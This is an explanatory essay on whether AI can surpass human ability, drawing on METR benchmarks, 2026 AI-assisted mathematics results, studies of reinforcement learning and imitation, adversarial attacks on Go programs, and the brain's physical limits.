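Suppose someone forecasts a party's share of the vote n times, starting afresh each time, and averages the results. Each forecast has the same bias, b, plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average is

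b² + σ²/n.

If a forecaster's estimates share a constant bias of 10 percentage points and have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 22 points for a single forecast, 14 for the average of four and 10.2 for the average of a hundred. It never falls below 10, because averaging reduces only the random error.

A person with unlimited time could reduce the bias by comparing old forecasts with the results, but they would then be learning from new evidence, and some evidence is permanently lost. If the only copy of a letter burned before anyone read it, a historian can't work out what it said by thinking longer. Harth himself says that for many practical questions, such as which career to choose, no one can get the relevant data within a lifetime.

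This objection shows that "indefinite progress" needs a supply of observations as well as time. It doesn't show that AI can go further than people, because missing evidence limits AI too. An AI might still do better than people with the same evidence if its biases are smaller than ours.

### People and AI agents on the same clock

In *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested how much people and AI agents gained from extra time. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code, and respond to the results. METR gave both groups seven open-ended AI research engineering tasks, such as making code run faster on specialised chips. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The agents used models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

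A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 meant matching a strong solution that METR had prepared. The experts scored above 0 in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the prepared solution in 24%.

| Total time per task | Who did better |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
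| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times faster than the experts, who also needed time to read the code before they could improve it. But the agents gained much less from extra time than the experts did, as Harth's model predicts for a system that has plenty of ideas but is bad at building on them. The 32 hours in the last row were spread over separate attempts, so that row doesn't show what anyone could achieve by working on a single solution for that long.

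Those models are now two years old. METR has since measured progress with task horizons, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly an hour by early 2025. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 6 to 98 hours because METR had almost run out of tasks that were hard enough. Even six hours would mean the horizon had doubled every four or five months since early 2025, which is about what Harth's reader had predicted.

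A long software job may consist of many small pieces that a programmer can do in any order, so a horizon of 14 hours doesn't mean 14 hours of dependent steps. The horizon is also a poor guide to reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI's horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas will be years to decades at 50% reliability, but hours or days at 90%.

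That gap is too large for a simple chain of steps to explain. If an AI had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its 90% horizon would be about 15% of its 50% horizon. An AI with a 50% chance of completing a five-year task would then have a 90% chance of completing a nine-month one. If its 90% horizon is instead a matter of days, some short tasks must be much harder for it than some very long ones, and no single number of steps, whether four or a thousand, could describe its performance.

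Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of AI ability began to improve faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. But these measures mostly test programming and mathematics. AI companies have concentrated on these subjects, and computers can check the answers, which makes it easy to train a model by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check.

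### The mathematics of 2026

The best evidence on very long chains of reasoning comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that all these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof he had found with Claude as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. It would take a person 16 years to read at one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day.

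Other people confirmed the proof within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of volunteers compiled the code. They used two separate tools to make sure it proved the Riemann hypothesis exactly as Lean's main library, Mathlib, states it. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

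The proof isn't a single chain of 17 million steps, because many of the lines establish separate facts that the proof combines only later. But an error in any line the theorem depended on would have made the checkers reject it. For reasoning that a program can check, Harth's figure of four steps was out of date within two years.

Claude worked with Levent Alpöge to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude had tried in August but produced only a lesser result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, dates the successful work from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge had chosen the problem as a student but planned to wait decades before attempting it, so that he could first learn the tools he might need. He wrote that he guided Claude to a way of combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting,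 and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Alpöge's example of Claude's contribution starts from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeated zeros more than once. To show that a set of N points is small, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated at least m times at every point in the set. N is then at most D/m, so the more often the zeros repeat, the better the bound. Repeated zeros involve derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so Claude proposed imitating the repetition with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it suggested a chain about √X long, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

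That looks more like having an idea than like following steps, though it is still unclear whether the proof contains a new concept. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Williams thinks the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to know yet whether it contains either. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page draft explanation, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements that it does not prove outright. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument soon and admits he doesn't yet have a good command of parts of it.

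People might have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a separate draft proof of more than 900 pages with other mathematicians months earlier, and Williams reports that Masullo wrote it without AI. Masullo says it still has serious problems. If he or someone else repairs it, the hypothesis will be an example of a problem that both people and AI can solve, and that AI helped to solve sooner.

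OpenAI's results of 6 October involved much less human guidance. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that the company had posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, all by an unreleased model, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz says in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so people chose the questions but usually did not direct the work. The model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems, and most were still too hard for it at that level of effort. The Xena Project found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that only about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable code, so mathematicians have to look for errors in the rest themselves.

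Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the clearest case of a long chain of reasoning without a new idea. Andrew Wiles had completed the first proof in the 1990s. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, took 11 days to write a complete proof of the theorem that a computer could check. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard had started a human project with the same aim and five years of funding. The agents' job was enormous, but the theorem was known to be true, they had a route to follow, and the proof assistant Lean could detect their mistakes.

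### What happened to Harth's forecast

Harth's ten-year forecast runs until 2035, and it was about general ability, so no theorem can settle it. But some of his reasons look weaker now. He wrote that models clearly couldn't do long research projects by themselves, and in mathematics they now can. His exception, that sequential reasoning might be a single trick, fits what has happened in mathematics and programming much better than his main forecast does. In the comments he said two or three years might be enough to tell whether the exception was right.

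Many others were also too cautious. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as of July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. When asked for the chance of a proof within about forty days, Claude gave 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated.

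Harth's distinction between reasoning that is easy to check and reasoning that isn't has held up better than the rest of his argument. He thought models were worse at reasoning that is hard to check, and worse still at forming new concepts. The evidence from 2026 comes overwhelmingly from problems with checkable answers, so it neither confirms nor refutes his view of those two abilities. When he wrote, he could also support his case for a long wait by pointing to the models' trouble with a puzzle about seven cards, but now that case depends on those two abilities being much harder to build.

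### The rising cost of new ideas

Civilisation is the best real example of human thought with a lot of time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb looked at how much research it takes to keep a field progressing. They write the relationship as

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research by the wage of a skilled worker. If a field progresses at a steady rate while the number of researchers grows, research productivity must be falling.

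Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. The doublings continued from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end each one took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. They also found declines in farming and medicine, and they estimate that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years.

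David Deutsch thinks the slowdown in discovery has social causes. The figures are consistent with this, because productivity in this equation is progress divided by effort, which would fall whether discoveries became harder or institutions wasted more of their researchers' time. But for Moore's law at least, the difficulty of the work is the better explanation, because chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to use their researchers well and had to overcome new physical problems each time they made transistors smaller. If Deutsch is right about other fields, AI may have a further advantage there, since it wouldn't spend time applying for grants.

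Progress can continue forever even if each step takes more research than the last. An 18-fold increase over some 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If that continued with a fixed number of researchers, enough to manage the first doubling in two years, the tenth doubling would take six or seven years, the fiftieth more than a thousand, and the hundredth about a million. With infinite time, the researchers could pass any level of performance that physics allowed, but within any period that matters to us, they would seem to have stopped.

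The record of research gives some support to the claim that people can keep making progress, though a few centuries of it can't rule out a ceiling further on. It doesn't support the idea that the pace would be tolerable, because people have kept the pace up by adding researchers, and they can't do that forever. If an industry with 100,000 researchers had to double their number every ten years, within about 165 years it would need as many researchers as there are people alive today.

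AI researchers would be much easier to add than human ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient programs cut the computing cost of the same AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If spending on chips also keeps growing as it has, they expect the effective computing power for AI to grow about tenfold a year.

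AI may also face diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues say that if each new ability takes many times more computing than the last, even exponential growth in computing would bring only slow progress. Chips and programs may also improve more slowly, since those improvements also depend on people and AI finding new ideas. But the number of human researchers has never grown close to tenfold in a year. If AI can do the same research, it could keep up a pace that people could not, even if new ideas are as hard for AI to find as they are for people.

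## Does learning from human work hold AI at the human level?

Adding millions of AI systems to do research would help much less if they could only repeat what people already know. Large language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that comes next in the text. A model that predicted the text perfectly would, it seems, write only as well as the people who wrote it.

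*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under strict conditions, learning from human work holds a model at the human level. The proof assumes that the model copies a group of experts perfectly and that each expert supplied an equal share of the answers. The model's answers are then a random mixture of theirs, so its average score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's and is usually lower. If one expert gets 40% of questions right and another gets 60%, the model gets 50%.

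The theorem applies only to a model that copies people and then answers exactly as they would. Whether it applies to real AI depends on what a model learns from prediction, how people use the model afterwards, and whether it learns from anything besides people.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two primes, and one line reads 8,051, 83, 97. The author chose 83 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,051 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. If the primes had hundreds of digits, an ordinary computer could still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no published method would let it factorise the product in a lifetime.

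Ordinary text can be hard to predict for similar reasons. Scientists who write up an experiment only have to report what happened, while a model predicting their text has to guess the result. An author may spend days on an essay, but a model has a fixed amount of computation for each word. Even mistakes can be hard to predict. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a character well enough to guess the character's errors. She can play those errors without being prone to them herself.

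Yudkowsky also called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Several readers objected. One pointed out that being human has no fixed level of difficulty either, because a more intelligent person would do better at most of what people try to do. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that training keeps rewarding improvements after a model reaches the human level.

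The narrower claim is right, and it is enough to show that the training task doesn't limit a model to human ability. But training doesn't necessarily produce the abilities it rewards. Yudkowsky himself thought it obvious that GPT models wouldn't learn to factorise large numbers from such lists. And even if a model could avoid the mistakes of the people whose text it learned from, it would still repeat those mistakes when continuing their text, because that would be the best prediction. Something other than the prediction task would have to get the model to use its greater ability.

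### Averaging out mistakes

A model that imitates people can do better than the average person it learned from if it always gives its most likely answer. Suppose 40% of chess players find the best move in some position, and the rest choose among ten bad moves, with 6% playing each. A perfect imitator finds the best move 40% of the time, but it would find it every time if it always played its most likely move. Engineers can get this effect by lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours likely answers.

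Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on the records of online chess games. The models learned only to predict the next character in a record, and never saw a board or a list of rules. One model learned from players rated up to 1,000 and another from players rated up to 1,300. At a temperature close to zero, both played at a rating of about 1,500. They exceeded the ratings of the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theorem would suggest.

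A third model learned from players rated up to 1,500 and did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves, which probably left fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a program that always plays the most popular move will fall into it every time and do worse than the players it copied.

Averaging can therefore make a model better than all of its teachers, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Zhang and colleagues say their experiment gives no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

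### Learning from results

AlphaZero went much further, and it learned from no human games. In self-play, the program's search usually finds a better move than its network's first choice, and the network learns from the search's moves. The improved network then helps the next search find even better moves. Search can play much better than the network alone. AlphaGo Zero's network was weaker than the best human players without search, but far stronger than them with it.

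A game-playing program doesn't need a stronger player to correct it, because the rules of the game determine who won. Most subjects have no such rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models could improve in a similar way to game-playing programs, by repeatedly using a lot of computing on each answer and then training the next model to give the best answers directly. They also warn that models trained only on their own output tend to stop improving or get worse. The process needs a way to tell which answers are better.

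Computers can often check answers in mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning on such problems, a model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program checks the final answers or runs the code. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because no person has to write a solution, the model could in principle learn a method that no person has used.

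But if all eight attempts fail, the usual training methods have no success to compare with the failures, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A language model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably. A Go program that plays itself doesn't have this difficulty, because one side wins every game.

### Does this training add ability or reliability?

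This limitation suggests that reinforcement learning may only make a model better at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after such training. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

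1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has only two problems. Before training, a model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% and never solves B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better when each model gets one attempt at each problem. With 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves both problems, and the trained model solves only A. Pass@1 is closer to measuring how often a model succeeds, while pass@k with a large k is closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all.

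Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The original models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues read the original model's successful answers to 25 problems that it rarely solved and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result.

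Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. The distilled model solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts. On this evidence, a model can learn new methods from a stronger model, but reinforcement learning mostly makes it choose well among the methods it already has.

However, pass@k has the same weakness as the infinite-time standard. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a program that typed at random would produce every correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Pass@k is therefore informative only if k is a practical number of attempts.

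Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the falling totals hide real gains. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't improve that chance, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it loses solutions to other problems. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that one model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. During training, the model began to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

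When they trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests. They then designed a method that concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. On a 2025 mathematics competition with 30 problems, this raised pass@256 from 53% to 63%, a gain of three problems. On the other three tests, pass@256 matched the original model's or exceeded it by less than half a percentage point. The original model may also have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

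The newest results mostly support Yue and colleagues. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with the models they started from on physics and mathematics problems. When the models' output was tightly limited, most of the change came from whether they finished within the limit, but when they had enough room, the gain came from being right more often. Problems that the original model had got wrong eight times added at most 2.1 percentage points to a trained model's score, after subtracting the problems that only the original model could solve. Yang examined 144 physics problems that seemed to be solvable only after training and confirmed just five. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

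Other studies look at whether models can combine skills in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 36 from 3, 5 and 7 as (5 + 7) × 3. After reinforcement learning, models could solve games with more numbers than the ones they were trained on, including some whose solutions had a structure that did not appear in training. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that required both, and almost always failed on problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

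*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests one reason for the disagreement. Models that had seen examples with two linked parts learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five. Models that had the separate skills but had seen no linked examples did not improve. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close a task is to what the model can already do.

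Even if reinforcement learning only improves reliability, that may be enough to take a model well past people. Suppose a proof needs fifty steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% a step, without teaching it any new steps, it will succeed about 60% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that practice on the solvable parts of a problem can give a model lines of reasoning it didn't have before.

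These studies also tested fairly small models. Those tested by Yue and colleagues and by Yang had at most 32 billion parameters. We can't determine from these studies how much reinforcement learning contributed to Claude's part in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or to OpenAI's manuscripts.

### The abstraction barrier

A model might combine known ideas better than anyone and still be unable to form a new one. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the abstraction barrier, and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People developed concepts such as force by watching and handling objects, then put them into words and equations. Language models start from the words and equations. If they can only recombine these, AI may surpass people only through speed and memory. People would then have a kind of creativity that language models lack, much as Deutsch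 thinks other animals lack ours.

Lerchner himself goes further and argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because it takes a being with experiences to connect symbols with physical reality. AlphaZero is some evidence that computation can discover them. It developed ideas about chess that were not typical of human games, and grandmasters could learn something from them. Lerchner could answer that a chess position already consists of symbols, and that the hard part is getting from the physical world to symbols. But much of mathematics consists of symbols too, so this answer would still allow that AI could form new mathematical concepts.

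The two versions of the hypothesis also suggest different remedies. If the only trouble is that models learn from text, they might overcome it by learning from cameras, instruments and their own experiments, as Genewein and colleagues propose. They add that experiments take time, so AI might form new concepts only as fast as it could test them. If new concepts require experience in Lerchner's sense, cameras won't help unless the system that uses them is conscious.

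Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

A model trained only on text from Newton's time probably couldn't discover general relativity, but a person who had read only the same books couldn't have done so either. More than two centuries passed between Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's, and in that time scientists built new instruments, ran many experiments and developed new mathematics. A fairer test would give the model roughly the knowledge Einstein had. Demis Hassabis has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity,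 as Einstein did in 1915.

### Models that know only old text

Researchers have begun to build models that could be tested this way. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English books, newspapers, patents and other text published before 1931. They suggest checking whether models like this can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the machines Turing described in 1936.

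So far, Levine and colleagues have reported an easier test. They showed models of this kind a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave the models 100 attempts at each new problem. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that moved it back. The model only had to change a plus sign to a minus sign, but the researchers think this suggests that it understood what an inverse is.

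These results fall far short of discovering a new concept, but they are only weak evidence that such models can't discover one. The model is small by current standards, and it learned from poorly transcribed text. When Levine and colleagues trained models on old text transcribed by conventional scanning software, the models learned only 30% as efficiently as they did from human transcriptions. Cleaning up the text raised this to about 70%. A better test would need a much larger model and cleaner text. Levine and colleagues estimate that there are over a trillion words and word fragments of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

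A success could also be misleading, because later knowledge can leak into the training text through wrong dates or modern introductions to old books. Talkie, for example, had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces a model with an earlier cutoff and checks for leaks by measuring how surprising 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 are to the model. Events from after the cutoff should be more surprising. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't avoid the problem, because this doesn't reliably remove what the model has learned about later years, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

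Another approach is to disguise historical examples by replacing the names. Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein explained some of the same observations, Lorentz with an invisible medium called the aether and Einstein with a new account of space and time. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model pairs of rival explanations like these and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when the descriptions used the real names, but only 48% of the time when the names were replaced, which is about what it would get by guessing.

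The model seems mostly to have remembered which scientist was right to rethink the problem. When the cases were disguised, it did badly on all of them except the Einstein case, where it still chose correctly every time. Because the experiment used only five cases and one fairly small model, it shows more about how famous examples can mislead than about what the best models can do. It also tested whether a model could recognise a new way of thinking, which should be easier than inventing one.

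### Groups of systems that can't pass the barrier

Genewein and colleagues think AI could surpass human organisations even if no single system ever exceeds human ability. Once a system is roughly at the human level, a company with enough chips could run millions of copies. Together, the copies could outperform any group of people by dividing up a problem, exchanging results much faster than people can talk, and starting work within hours, whereas a new human researcher needs years of training.

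How far this would go depends on why the individual systems fail to form new concepts. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the concept needed to solve a problem, a million independent attempts have about a 63% chance of finding it. If the chance is zero, adding copies won't help. In practice, copies of one model would tend to miss the same ideas, so their attempts would be far from independent. A group that couldn't form new concepts might still do nearly all the other work of science better than people, with people supplying the occasional new one. Genewein and colleagues leave open which kinds of problem such groups could solve.

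### Recent discoveries

A recent competition to find unusual elliptic curves suggests how far AI can get with an old idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 17. Two solutions to this equation are (−2, 3) and (−1, 4). The straight line through them, y = x + 5, meets the curve again at (4, 9), a third solution. A curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to produce all its rational solutions (those that use only whole numbers and fractions) by steps like this one. This curve has rank 2. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have a limit.

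Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record reached 29 only in 2024. Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) that AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006.

We would expect these records if the abstraction barrier exists, since AI took a human idea further and faster than people had. But we would also expect them if AI could form new concepts and didn't need one here. Mathematicians had the same technique for almost twenty years, and no one takes their use of it as evidence that they can't have new ideas. The records count against the simpler argument that a model can at best match the people whose work it learned from, because no one had written down a curve of rank 32 for a model to copy.

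The weaknesses in cryptography announced this month are harder to interpret. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

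Cryptographers look for weaknesses in widely used algorithms for a living, so this is strong evidence that AI can find important things human experts have missed. It is unknown whether the models combined published techniques in a way no one had tried or came up with a new concept.

That two companies made such discoveries separately doesn't show whether the discoveries involved new concepts. If they found the same weaknesses, the necessary ideas may already have been in the literature both companies' models learned from. But Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and most people would agree that it contained new concepts. Mathematicians will be able to judge only when they can read the methods, which the companies have good reason to keep secret while the affected algorithms are still in use.

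## Do narrow superhuman systems show that general ability can exceed ours?

Finding a weakness in a cipher is remarkable, but it is a feat in one field, like winning at Go. AlphaGo beat the best Go players, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist could unaided. Many people conclude from such feats that the human level is no barrier and that sooner or later a machine will surpass us at everything.

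A Go program can learn from millions of games because fixed rules determine who won each one. AlphaFold's engineers had a similar advantage, because they could score predictions against the shapes of many thousands of proteins that laboratories had already measured. Someone who reforms a school system may wait ten years for results, and will never find out what a different reform would have done. Genewein and colleagues don't count AlphaGo or AlphaFold as superintelligent, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

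Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), saw no sharp distinction between learning Go and learning everything else. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he argues that human civilisation, like AlphaGo Zero, taught itself by a kind of self-play, since "we didn't learn from aliens". That is true, and it shows that general ability can arise without a teacher. But civilisation took thousands of years, with feedback from harvests, wars and experiments, while AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days.

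Perhaps general ability is only a large collection of narrow ones. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, suggests that an agent with all the abilities of existing AI systems would outperform any single person on average. But the agent would also have to recognise which system suited a new problem, break up problems that suited none of them, and notice when a system had failed. These skills are a large part of what people mean by general ability. The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) similarly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that machines as a class have long been able to outrun and outlift us, yet no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

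### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Even within Go, a superhuman program turned out to have weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. It learned only from its own moves, so it was learning to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well.

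The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all of its next thousand games. They trained another attacker, which leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before it loses the ring.

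| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but human amateurs beat the attacker, so their strengths can't be ranked on a single scale.

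People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically any opponent.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo, which examined 4,096 positions a move.

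Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences and trained new attackers against each. Two of the defences relied on more practice:

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's practice on rings, up to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's practice on rings, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
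| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

They estimate that KataGo is superhuman when it searches about 64 or more positions per move. The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and it needed only 6% as much computing to train as KataGo had. The attackers in the other rows used variations on the ring. As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level Go program around a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame, but ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

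A person sees at once that the variations are the same idea, and anyone can teach a beginner to avoid it. KataGo's network had seen many examples and still hadn't learned the general idea. This is good evidence that a system can be far better than us on average in its own field and still lack something a novice can learn in an afternoon.

Human champions might have blind spots as strange as the one that attacks exposed in KataGo. Go players had used KataGo since 2019 without finding that blind spot, and it took a machine to discover it. No one can freeze a human champion, make copies and play millions of games against them to find a weakness, so the attacks aren't evidence that people have no such weaknesses. But the attacks do undermine the inference from a high average score to reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, which a system with general ability would face all the time.

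### Limits of the brain

The brain's physical limits are a better reason than AlphaGo to think that general ability could exceed ours. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second and send signals at no more than a few hundred metres a second. It runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Carlsmith (2021) concludes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, because other thinking systems could escape some or all of these constraints.

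A signal moving at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer as wide as a small country could, in principle, pass messages from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

According to Genewein and colleagues, digital minds have advantages that grow as computers improve. AI systems can take in several books in seconds, think faster on faster chips, hold far more in working memory than people can, and move to better hardware. Each copy of a model starts with everything the original had learned, and the copies can pool their later experience by averaging the changes that learning makes to each one.

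Someone who thinks AI can surpass us only in speed and memory can accept nearly all of this, though a larger working memory might also let a mind understand theories that we can't. Genewein and colleagues report a suggestion from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that we benefit from taking in and passing on information slowly, because it forces us to form compact, abstract ideas. A machine that can take in whole libraries may have no need to form them. But engineers could impose the same limit on a machine if it helped, though they can't easily remove it from a brain.

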